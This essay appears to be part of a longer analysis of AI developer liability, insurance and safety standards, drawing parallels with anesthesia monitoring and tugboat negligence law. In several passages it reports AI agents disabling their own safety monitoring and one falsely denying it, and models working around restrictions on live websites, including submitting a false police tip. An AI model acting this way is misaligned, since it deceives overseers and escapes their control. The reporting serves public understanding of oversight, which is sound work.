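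Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, shows why so many miles can still be too few. When a customer's own record is thin, actuaries (the statisticians who set insurance prices) blend it with the average of a wider group. The share that the customer's own record gets is called its credibility:

Z = w / (w + K)

Here *w* is the amount of experience, such as miles driven. *K* is large when results fluctuate a lot by chance and small when customers differ from each other. Jang applied a more elaborate version of this method to 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas. The cities' credibility was between 0.12 and 0.46, so even the best-documented city's estimate should rest mostly on data from elsewhere. An insurer that wants a rate for one software version in one city has much less data.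 Each new release can also change the risk suddenly, whereas human drivers as a group change slowly.

The Waymo studies also don't show which safeguards work. They compare an entire car with human drivers, so a reader can't tell whether the sensors, the software or the choice of roads explains the results. Comparing one release with the next might help, but each release has few crashes.

Waymo publishes its mileage, so researchers can calculate how often its vehicles crash. Other driverless-car companies have to report crashes but not miles, which according to IIHS makes their crash rates impossible to know. An insurer of frontier AI developers would have the same problem unless the developers told it how many conversations their models hold and how many tasks their agents carry out.

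### The lawsuits over chatbots

Chatbot lawsuits are closer to frontier developers' business. OpenAI faces a series of suits from individuals alleging harm to children and adults, with some suits involving growing delusions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns*. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026) puts the number of private suits at more than a dozen.

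State attorneys general also began suing over chatbot harm in 2026. In December 2025, 42 of them had written to more than a dozen technology companies asking for stronger safeguards against sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with whatever they say) and delusional outputs. Kentucky filed the first state lawsuit on January 8, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). It accused Character Technologies, maker of the chatbot app Character.AI, of leading children to self-harm. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1 for negligence, violations of product liability law and deceptive practices. Later that month, Fortune (2026) reported that several states had subpoenaed OpenAI about the safety of its users. Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14.

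Some companies had begun changing their policies and practices to prepare for investigations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). OpenAI said in June that the latest version of ChatGPT had more safeguards to protect vulnerable children and adults and direct them to help (Miller, *US state AGs' probe into ChatGPT adds to growing legal pressure*, 2026). It had also advertised "always-on teen safety protections" to parents on LinkedIn, according to PPC Land's account of the Florida case. Florida's Attorney General calls such assurances false and begins the *Complaint* (2026) by disputing what OpenAI says about its parental controls.

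This looks like the early part of the anesthesia story, with alarming injuries, expensive lawyers and an industry that has started to adjust. There are about as many private suits as there were major accidents at Harvard, but nobody has reviewed the cases together as the Harvard committee did. Each AI company holds its own conversation logs, and no insurer has a file covering several companies. The state investigators, who are demanding internal documents from OpenAI, may come closest to such a review.

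Outsiders also can't tell whether the new safeguards work. If fewer families sue next year, that could mean chatbots have become safer, vulnerable people have moved to another app, or lawyers have lost interest. Cases can take years to close, which is an even bigger problem here than in medicine. An anesthesiologist in 1989 could still learn from a 1974 claim because patients' need for oxygen hadn't changed. By the time a chatbot case closes, the company will probably have replaced the model several times.

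### Do small harms teach anything about large ones?

In both anesthesia and driving, minor incidents provide evidence about serious ones. A loose tube that someone noticed had the same cause as one that killed a patient. Waymo's cars have fewer serious crashes as well as fewer minor ones, presumably because the same skills prevent both. Whether this holds for AI depends on whether small harms and catastrophes would have the same causes.

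A rule that prevented small break-ins by rogue agents could well prevent some of the large ones. The OpenAI agent that got into the Australian Medicare portal did little direct damage, but a more capable agent that did the same thing to a power grid might do a great deal. Filters against misuse are similar, since every request for help with a cyberattack tests the filter that a terrorist would have to get past. The chatbot suits are much less informative about catastrophes. Developers may learn a lot from them about sycophancy and lonely teenagers, but hardly anything about how to stop someone from making a pathogen.

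A safeguard's success rate may differ even between incidents with the same cause. Breathing tubes come loose at random, but a criminal looks for the one request in a thousand that a filter misses, so a filter that stops 99.9% of ordinary attempts might stop far fewer of the serious ones. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, accepts that insurers face significant extra hurdles when losses involve deliberate misuse.

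AI agents can interfere with their own monitoring, which anesthesia patients did not do. On October 20, 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken their own safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). If the worst failures also involve disabled monitoring, they are the most likely to be missing from the claims data.

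### Incident reports in place of claims

Reports of this kind are AI's closest equivalent to Cooper's critical incidents. By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes Claude models taking unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most of these cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

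That common cause suggests a rule, and Anthropic adopted one when it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It did so without a lawsuit or an insurer's involvement. A few dozen incidents described this well might be more useful for choosing safeguards than hundreds of lawsuits.

But Cooper was a researcher asking clinicians about their mistakes, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic choose what to publish about themselves. They may leave out embarrassing cases, and they can't report what they never noticed. In July a Claude model submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, and the incident was detected and reported only two months later. The published cases also don't include the total number of agent tasks, so readers can't tell whether nineteen incidents happened in ten thousand tasks, which would be terrible, or in ten billion, which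 would be remarkably good.

Laws can remove some of that choice. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report them within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). The two-month delay over the police tip would have broken these deadlines only if the tip counted as critical, which seems doubtful because the police website marked it as spam. Cooper's data were valuable because most of his incidents had done no harm, and a law limited to critical incidents will miss most such events.

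Even if AI incidents were reported, the data could be hard to use, as the federal reporting rules for driverless cars suggest. The rules cover even minor crashes but not mileage, and researchers had to read the reports by hand to make them comparable with human crashes. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) calls this method unsustainable as the fleets grow. AI incidents vary much more than car crashes, so reports without common definitions would be even harder to use.

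### Can insurers model what they haven't seen?

Insurers cover some disasters for which they have few past claims by modeling how a loss could happen, estimating the probability of each step and combining the results. Trout calls this causal risk modeling and says insurers use it for hurricanes and other natural catastrophes, nuclear accidents, terrorism and pandemics.

His best example is nuclear power. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers put the chance of serious damage to a reactor core at roughly 1 in 400 per reactor per year. The latest government-commissioned report had estimated 1 in 20,000. A 1992 review of accidents found that the insurers had been closer to the truth. This is impressive, but it may somewhat overstate how well they judged the risk. Insurers add a margin for costs, profit and uncertainty, so a premium can imply a higher probability than anyone at the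 company believes.

Terrorism is the counterexample. Before September 11, 2001, American insurers typically included terrorism coverage in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion, and they quickly excluded terrorism or raised their prices. At Chicago's O'Hare Airport, the premium per dollar of coverage rose more than 275-fold. Underwriters now have terrorism models, which they consider very uncertain but better than nothing.

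Trout argues that insurers price known unknowns fairly well but fail badly on unknown unknowns. During COVID-19, for example, life insurers had pandemics in their models and coped, while business interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and took heavy losses. On this view, it helps that developers' safety frameworks already name some ways AI could cause a catastrophe, such as cyberattacks.

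An insurer can identify a risk and still be far from able to price it. To model an AI-assisted attack, it might multiply the chances that somebody attempts the attack, that the safeguards fail, that the model's help makes the difference, and that the attack then succeeds. If each estimate could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the product could be wrong by a factor of 81. Testers can narrow some of these estimates, for example by attacking the safeguards themselves, but they can do little to narrow the chance that somebody attempts an attack. Every new model may also change the other three. Nuclear insurers at least covered reactors that changed little for decades and that inspectors could visit.

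Trout concedes that pricing each developer's risk will be very hard, but argues that an insurer can require precautions without knowing how much they reduce risk. Cyber insurers, whose own data are poor, often refuse to cover a company unless its employees need more than a password to log in. An AI insurer could similarly require protection against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document to hijack an agent that reads it. The Harvard committee also wrote its rules without any estimate of how many lives they would save, but it could use an insurer's complete files to choose precautions. An AI insurer would have to start from the incidents that developers decide to disclose.

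## Is there an agreed practice that a court could hold AI developers to?

A victim who can trace her injury to an AI developer and has records of what happened must still tell the jury what a careful developer would have done differently. In an anesthesia case, an expert could point to the Harvard or ASA standards. AI developers have published a great deal about safety, but very little of it would give a jury a similar standard.

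### Custom in medicine and on tugboats

American courts have traditionally let doctors set their own standard of care. A doctor who did what competent colleagues normally do was not negligent, even if a jury would have preferred something safer. Exceptions are rare. In a famous one, *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington State held ophthalmologists liable for not giving a woman in her early thirties a pressure test for glaucoma, although the specialty didn't routinely test anyone under 40. The test was cheap and harmless, but she didn't get it until she had lost part of her sight.

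In most other trades, following custom helps a defendant but doesn't settle the case. The leading case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a storm sank two of the barges. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so the captains missed the weather reports that had sent other tugs to shelter. Most tug owners didn't supply radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway because a radio cost little, and wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) uses the case to argue that voluntary AI standards already carry legal weight, because American courts ask what practice was reasonable, not just what was common.

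AI developers don't belong to a licensed profession, so a court would presumably treat them more like tug owners than like doctors, which partly helps plaintiffs. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts generally treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. But a company that followed them can still lose, and if every developer skipped a cheap and obvious precaution, all of them could be found negligent.

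But Hand's case was easy because the radio existed, one tug company already supplied it, and anyone could see how a storm warning would have saved the barges. Someone suing an AI developer could make a similar argument if a competitor used a safeguard that the developer lacked. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), for example, the company runs classifiers (separate models that screen prompts and answers) to block help with chemical and biological weapons. If a developer without classifiers gave a terrorist a recipe for such a weapon, its lawyers would struggle to argue that classifiers were impractical. If no developer had the safeguard, the jury would have to decide for itself whether someone should have built it.

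### Why anesthesiologists could agree and AI developers haven't

Anesthesiologists were unusually well placed to write common rules. They had trained in similar hospital programs, and a single national society represented them. They also did much the same work with much the same machines, so one page of rules could cover operating rooms in both Boston and Denver.

Anesthesiologists had little reason to compete over safety. One who bought a pulse oximeter didn't lose patients to a colleague who hadn't. Insurance also gave them a reason to want their colleagues to be careful, since the whole specialty shared one relative rate and everyone paid more when colleagues made expensive mistakes.

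A frontier AI developer that delays a model to make it safer may lose customers to one that doesn't. In its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that approach in February 2026 and now argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It therefore separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends to the whole industry. It "cannot commit" to following the recommendations on its own, though it has made some further commitments that apply when it is confident that its competitors are doing the same.

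This reasoning may well be correct. But it means that one of the developers most willing to write rules for itself doesn't think it can follow its own recommendations until others do, so the industry doesn't yet have a custom.

The developers test models for dangerous capabilities before release, attack their own safeguards to find weaknesses (red teaming), and let outsiders assess some of the results. But they disagree about which results should stop a release.

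Developers define their thresholds for biological weapons differently. Anthropic's lower threshold is met when a model can significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential. OpenAI's 2025 threshold compared a model's help to novices with what they could have done using the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind's 2025 threshold depended on how much expected harm a model would add in the hands of people with low to medium resources. A model could plausibly cross one of these thresholds and not the others, so in court each side's expert would pick the one that suited their client.

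Developers also decide for themselves whether they have crossed a threshold. One of Anthropic's thresholds is a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes from AI doing the research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes how the company told investors on November 10, 2026 that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had seen in current ones. A document dated the day before said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. Anthropic deserves some credit for announcing this. But a jury could hardly tell from these statements when the company's duties changed, or whether a rival with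 similar models had crossed the same threshold without mentioning it. Van der Merwe and colleagues also worry that the companies most eager to deploy may simply be the ones most optimistic about their own models.

The frameworks also change quickly. Anthropic's online version history lists eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026, and a ninth took effect in July. Five of the nine date from 2026. Some revisions strengthened oversight, such as one in April 2026 that gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in Anthropic's governance, the power to request external reviews of the company's risk reports. Others weakened requirements. In May 2025, eight days before it first activated its next security standard, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that the standard had to withstand. The ASA, by comparison, took about three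 years to make the first big change to its standards, requiring pulse oximetry.

Despite these revisions, a framework can still be useful as evidence, since a jury can look at the version in force when the injury happened. But a custom forms when many people do the same thing for some time, so a document that one company rewrites every few weeks is far from being one.

### A blood pressure reading and a "strong argument"

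If a patient's chart showed twenty minutes between blood pressure readings, a juror with no medical training could see that the anesthetist had broken Harvard's five-minute rule. The plaintiff would still need an expert to explain why the gap mattered, but nobody could reasonably dispute that it existed.

In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic commits to keeping its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as the first ones it built for this purpose, which is about as specific as such commitments get. If the company had switched the classifiers off, a jury could find a breach as easily as in the anesthesia case. If they were running and a terrorist got past them, the jury would have to decide whether they were "at least as robust" as the originals. One expert could testify that they blocked more of the known jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards),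 and another that attackers had improved faster than the classifiers. Both might be right, since the commitment doesn't specify a test.

Anthropic's industry-wide recommendation on the same risk would be even harder to apply. It calls on a developer to make a "strong argument" that individual users and small teams won't become "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". A jury has no way to measure how strong such an argument is, and "significantly" could be read in many ways. Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's, and it would like third parties to judge which arguments are adequate.

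A few goals look more like the five-minute rule. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself a deadline of January 1, 2027 to build an in-house method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company compared its automated system with bounties run between April and September, and marked the goal as completed in October. A jury could check the date and read the comparison. But Anthropic graded itself, and a defense lawyer would point out that its policy describes the roadmap's goals as "not hard commitments".

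Anesthesiologists could write a narrow rule because they knew what went wrong and how to detect it. AI developers would have to guess which measurement matters for a catastrophe that hasn't happened, and a precise rule about the wrong measurement might be worse than a vague rule about the right thing. So some of this vagueness reflects real uncertainty about what to measure.

### What the state laws add

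Three states now require safety frameworks by law. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow one. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists ten topics the framework must cover, including thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and the protection of model weights. Developers must review the framework every year, and if they materially change it, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The wording in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is nearly identical.

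| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer must publish and follow a framework | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From January 2028 |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

All three laws let companies set their own standards. A California State Assembly committee noted that SB 53 doesn't prescribe particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. The legislatures in California and New York found that the major developers had already made it "an industry best practice" to create, use and publish frameworks. A plaintiff could quote this finding against a large developer that had no framework, but the finding doesn't specify what a good framework contains.

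Agreement is growing on the limited point that developers should have a framework. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus on implementing and publishing frameworks. OpenAI has endorsed the three-state approach as the foundation for a de facto national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Having a framework may become customary within a few years.

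There is a reasonable case for stopping there. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can track. But the Harvard committee avoided a milder version of this problem by letting each anesthetist choose from a list of monitoring methods. Lawmakers could similarly require developers to test for certain dangers before every release but let them choose the tests.

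An injured person can't sue a developer merely for breaking one of these laws. The California Legislature let only the state's attorney general collect the fines, and New York and Illinois did much the same. But California and New York also preserved everyone's rights under existing law, so a victim can still sue for negligence and show the jury the developer's framework. If the developer broke its framework, the victim's lawyers might also argue that it broke a safety statute, since the state laws require developers to follow their own frameworks. Breaking a safety statute can itself count as evidence of negligence. The developer would reply that the legislature deliberately kept private plaintiffs from enforcing the statute. No court seems to have decided the question.

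Even if she won that argument, it would help only with certain injuries. The laws require frameworks for catastrophic risk, which they define as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The frameworks needn't cover frequent harms, which are the ones most likely to reach a court. A family suing over a chatbot's conversations with their son, for example, would gain little from a framework about bioweapons.

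The Illinois audits could give plaintiffs better evidence. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to assess whether it has substantially complied with the law. The auditor's report must describe and explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The developer can't make payment depend on the results, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. It must also keep the full report, which a victim's lawyers would request immediately, for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterward.

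But the auditor would mostly compare the developer's conduct with the developer's own framework, so a company with weak commitments could get an excellent report. Latham & Watkins also expect few firms to qualify as auditors at first, because financial auditors often lack AI expertise and AI safety researchers often lack audit experience.

Outside the statutes, plaintiffs could turn to documents from industry groups and government. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, is the nearest equivalent to the ASA. It publishes papers on testing, safeguards and outside assessment, which tend to describe current practice and options more than set requirements. That might still be enough in some cases, since the hospital in the *Washington* case lost for not providing a capnograph, which the ASA had only "encouraged". Plaintiffs could also cite the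 federal government's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Kierans and colleagues think courts could give it weight, but they also want it to include more detailed templates and clearer records of how companies weigh risks.

### The incentive to promise less

If a plaintiff can use a developer's framework against it, the developer has a reason to promise less. For example, one company might promise to test its models every three months, and another to test them "as appropriate". If both test after four months and both models cause the same injury, the first company has broken its framework and may owe a fine as well as damages, while the second, which was equally careful, has arguably done nothing wrong.

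In one small case, Anthropic has already relaxed a rule after breaking it. Its original policy required testing every three months, and one round finished three days late. Anthropic disclosed the delay when it reviewed the policy's first year, and extended the interval to six months, saying it wanted to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. That reason is sensible, and the delay almost certainly did no harm, but the original rule was one of the few that a jury could have applied just by checking dates.

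A developer can also separate its ambitions from its legal duties. Anthropic calls its policy voluntary and deals with laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents. The company may simply want to keep the policy short, as it explains, and it attributes the 2026 rewrite to competition, not to lawsuits. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee, adds that the company could always revise its commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But whatever the motive, the separation makes it harder to fine a company for falling short of its most ambitious document. (A plaintiff in an ordinary negligence case could still try to use both.)

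Some legal rules, however, give companies some protection when they adopt stricter precautions. In *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005), New York's highest court held that breaking an internal rule isn't evidence of negligence if the rule demands more than reasonable care. And if a developer tightens its framework after a disaster, federal courts generally won't let a plaintiff use that change to prove negligence.

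Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a jury that thinks the whole industry has been careless can find against a developer that kept all of its modest promises, which limits how much a company gains by promising little. This would be a strong deterrent if juries could easily recognize carelessness in AI development. As long as they can't, a modest promise is probably safer for the company than an ambitious one. The fines hardly matter to companies of this size, so if companies do make their promises vaguer, it would be mainly because they fear large damages awards.

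### Should juries decide at all?

Critics of AI liability think randomly chosen jurors and generalist judges should not settle such technical questions. Van der Merwe and colleagues consider this concern arguable. Courts usually address it by relying on industry standards and expert witnesses, but many of the field's leading researchers have close professional and social ties to the developers, so a plaintiff may have trouble finding an independent expert who understands frontier models.

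Some critics would prefer a safe harbor, which would protect developers from liability if they followed an approved standard. Opponents reply that developers can already offer compliance as evidence of care, and that juries should stay free to decide that compliance was not enough when the companies wrote the standard themselves. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that a safe harbor would weaken the incentive to do more than the standard requires, and might freeze safety practices while the field is still young. They also see advantages in the courts, because judges can consider each case in light of what people knew at the time, and companies would find it harder to lobby courts in many states than a single agency.

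The critics are right that a jury is badly placed to decide whether a developer's argument for the safety of a new model was strong enough. Strict liability appeals to some lawyers partly because it would avoid that question. But juries often decide simpler questions, such as whether a company skipped a test it had promised or ignored a warning from its own engineers. A safe harbor would be easier to defend if someone other than the developers wrote the standard.

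### The antitrust problem

Developers who try to write a common standard must be careful about antitrust law. The Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a safety rationale does not automatically excuse them. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding was justified because low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, had packed a standards meeting with new members to keep plastic conduit out of a fire-safety code, and the Court refused them antitrust immunity. Companies can also use an agreement to hold safety back. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls,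 and the carmakers settled.

Anesthesiologists also compete with each other, and the Justice Department had sued the ASA in the 1970s over a guide that members used to set fees. (The ASA won in 1979.) But a rule about measuring blood pressure didn't fix anybody's fees or limit the number of operations. An agreement between AI developers to run the same bioweapons tests would probably be legal for the same reason. It would be much riskier for them to agree not to release models above a certain capability until everyone had certain safeguards. That agreement would restrict what customers could buy, and smaller developers might complain that the largest had designed it to keep them out.

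Under a 2004 federal law, standards bodies that follow open procedures and notify the government don't face the triple damages usual in antitrust cases, but the companies taking part still can. Developers who want a rule that binds all of them could more safely lobby for it together, because antitrust law generally allows competitors to do so even when the law they want would restrict competition.

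## Is any AI safeguard as cheap and easy to check as a pulse oximeter?

Even without an agreed standard, a jury could find an AI developer negligent for skipping a precaution as cheap and obvious as the tugboats' radios. In the 1980s the pulse oximeter and the capnograph were nearly that cheap and obvious. A few AI safeguards are too, but they mostly address everyday harms. Precautions against catastrophes tend to cost more, and outsiders have trouble telling whether they work, or even whether the developer took them.

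### How the monitors give warning

A pulse oximeter shines red and infrared light through a fingertip. Hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, absorbs the two kinds of light differently depending on whether it is carrying oxygen. The device estimates the oxygen level in arterial blood from the part of the signal that pulses with each heartbeat, and shows it as a percentage, normally in the high nineties. Many models also beep at a lower pitch as the level falls, so the anesthetist can hear the change while looking elsewhere.

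The capnograph measures carbon dioxide in each breath. If the breathing tube is in the windpipe, the trace rises every time the patient breathes out. If the tube is in the esophagus, the trace goes nearly flat within a few breaths, because the stomach contains little carbon dioxide. The trace also goes flat if the tube comes loose from the ventilator.

The oximeter reacts more slowly to a misplaced tube. Anesthetists usually give extra oxygen before they insert the tube, which can keep a healthy patient's reading near normal for several minutes. But both devices can warn the anesthetist while there is still time to move the tube or reconnect a hose. In the *Washington* case, the first clear sign was the color of the patient's blood.

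An insurer or a hospital administrator could check for the monitors without understanding any of this. They could see whether the device was in the operating room, and the anesthetist wrote its readings on the patient's chart. They could also find out after an accident that a monitor had been missing. APSF noted in the 1980s that even basic monitoring was absent in many of the accident cases in nationwide insurance data. In *Bridging the mismatch*, a study of new anesthesia equipment in a low-resource setting, observers of 870 operations recorded pulse oximeters in use in 827 and capnographs in 10.

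An insurer that confirmed a monitor was in the room learned something useful, even though the monitor's presence didn't guarantee that anyone was paying attention to it. According to *Capnography sensor use is associated with reduction of adverse outcomes*, adding a capnograph is unlikely to help much if staff don't know how to use the information.

### Working out whether the monitors were worth it

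Learned Hand, the judge in the tugboat case, later proposed a way to decide which precautions a careful person should take. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a barge had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk while its attendant was away. Hand reasoned that a precaution is due when

B < P × L

Here *B* is the burden (cost) of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm and *L* the size of the loss. Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so *P* should be the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of the harm.

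In a 1988 cost study, Whitcher and colleagues estimated that the anesthesiologist and the hospital together paid $69,429 a year in premiums per operating room, which can stand in for the expected cost of injuries. Assuming 1,000 patients a year, their rate of 1.5 paid claims per 10,000 anesthetics would give a room a 15% chance of a paid claim each year. The premium then implies an average loss of about $463,000 per claim.

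They proposed nine monitors, including the oximeter and the capnograph, and assumed that these would prevent half the injuries. That would lower the yearly probability of a claim by 7.5 percentage points, so P × L is 0.075 × $463,000, or about $34,700. Co-author Allen Ream, a Stanford anesthesiologist, put the yearly cost of the monitors at about $7,000 per room. *Monitoring Seen Cost-Effective in Injury Prevention* (Ream, 1988) lists purchase prices of $5,500 for a pulse oximeter, $4,600 for a capnograph and $22,500 for the full set, which would pay for itself in about eight months.

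The weak point is the assumption that they would prevent half of all injuries, which Ream admits is difficult to prove. Later trials didn't settle it. The large trial found no difference in deaths, and the review *Pulse oximetry* describes another with 1,219 patients recovering from surgery. In that trial, 6.7% of patients on continuous oximetry went to intensive care, compared with 8.5% of those whom staff checked only as needed, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

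But the estimate doesn't have to be very good. At $7,000 a year, the monitors are worth buying if they prevent just over 10% of the expected losses, so the estimate could be almost five times too high without changing the decision. Other errors partly cancel out. Premiums overstate the cost of injuries because they include the insurer's own expenses, but they also understate it because they leave out harm that nobody was paid for.

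The Hand test can also rule out a precaution. Ream describes an editorial that argued for a longer list of monitors, at about four times the cost, because this was still less than the expected savings. This reasoning is faulty because the first nine monitors had already produced most of those savings. The extra $21,000 a year would be justified only if the extra monitors prevented at least $21,000 of further harm.

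### The same calculation for an AI developer

An AI developer can usually estimate the burden of its precautions. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities takes staff and computing time, and one model needs many tests. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate assessments for weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and runs to more than 90 pages. Tighter security slows researchers who need the model weights. Misuse filters use computing power and sometimes block harmless questions, such as one from a biology teacher. If a developer delays training or release, it loses sales and perhaps its lead over competitors.

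The benefits are much harder to estimate. A capability test prevents harm only if the developer acts on the result. The benefit of better security is the damage that thieves would otherwise have done with the weights, and a filter helps only against people who couldn't have got the same assistance elsewhere. Two precautions from late 2026 have unusually exact figures, but we can't tell from them whether the benefit was worth the cost.

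The first comes from Moonshot, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights for anyone to download. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, while a version trained with that material solved 90.5% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The precaution lowered the score by 9.5 points and presumably made the model less useful to security teams that look for flaws in order to fix them.

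The cuts may have done little to reduce crime, because a criminal who wanted the best free hacking tool could download a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, instead. By Moonshot's count, that model scored 85.7%, only 4.8 points below the one Moonshot held back. The cuts therefore denied the criminal only those 4.8 points. And since the weights of Moonshot's released model are public, someone with enough data and computing power could try to train the missing skills back in.

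Still, Moonshot's precaution may well have been worth its cost. The last few points of the test score may represent the most difficult flaws, which could also be the most damaging, and nobody can recall an open model after release. But a court would need to know how many attacks the precaution prevented, and a test score can't show that.

Anthropic's precaution probably cost more. In November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, when a model learns from huge amounts of data.) The company wanted time to secure the weights better and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers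 are rarely more than a few months apart.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, since Anthropic's other research continues. The group thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic is also trying out a shorter measure, a 14-day wait before it uses a new model for AI research, which has a larger effect in the same forecasting model. If Anthropic kept this up, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

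This forecast covers only part of what Anthropic hoped to gain. Six weeks of security work might prevent a theft of the weights, which would be a large benefit even if dangerous capabilities arrived no later. The AI Futures Project didn't estimate that benefit, and doing so would be very hard.

Suppose the six-week delay cost Anthropic $1 billion, an invented figure. To pass the Hand test, the delay would have to cut the probability of a $20 billion catastrophe by more than five percentage points, which is a lot to expect from six weeks. For a $10 trillion catastrophe, a cut of just over a hundredth of a percentage point would be enough, but nobody can measure a change that small. The result therefore depends on which catastrophe the jury has in mind, whereas any reasonable estimate gave the same result for the monitors.

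Some people would argue that the cost of almost any precaution is small compared with the loss of millions of lives, which is why many safety researchers don't wait for proof that a safeguard works. If the loss is large enough, the same reasoning could require a developer not to build the model at all. The AI Futures Project comes close to this position. It wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate a slowdown with China. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, and that the right choices can make the risks very small. They disagree about the probabilities, and a jury applying Hand's formula would have to decide who was right.

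### What an outsider can check

Insurers and courts also need to know whether a developer took the precaution. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that most outside assessments of AI developers rely on public information and products, although meaningful assurance requires access to non-public information. Developers that give assessors more access can substantially influence the assessment's timing and scope and whether it is published.

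Both precautions above show the problem. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) pointed out that nobody outside Moonshot could check the company's figures until it published the weights. Even now, an outsider with a copy of the test could confirm the 81% but not the 90.5%, which belongs to a version that Moonshot did not release. An insurer would want to reward the size of the reduction, but would still have to take Moonshot's word for it.

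In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a LessWrong reader asked whether there was any way to know that Anthropic's delay was real. The reader suggested that the company might have finished one round of pretraining and planned to spend the time on later stages anyway. Another commenter replied that someone would blow the whistle if the announcement were a cover. That commenter may be right, and there is no evidence that the delay was fake, but an anesthetist's insurer could check whether a room had an oximeter without relying on a whistleblower.

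Amodei's proposal would help with this. He wants the law to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. Someone with that access could check whether a training run had been delayed, but would find it harder to tell how much safer the delay made the next model.

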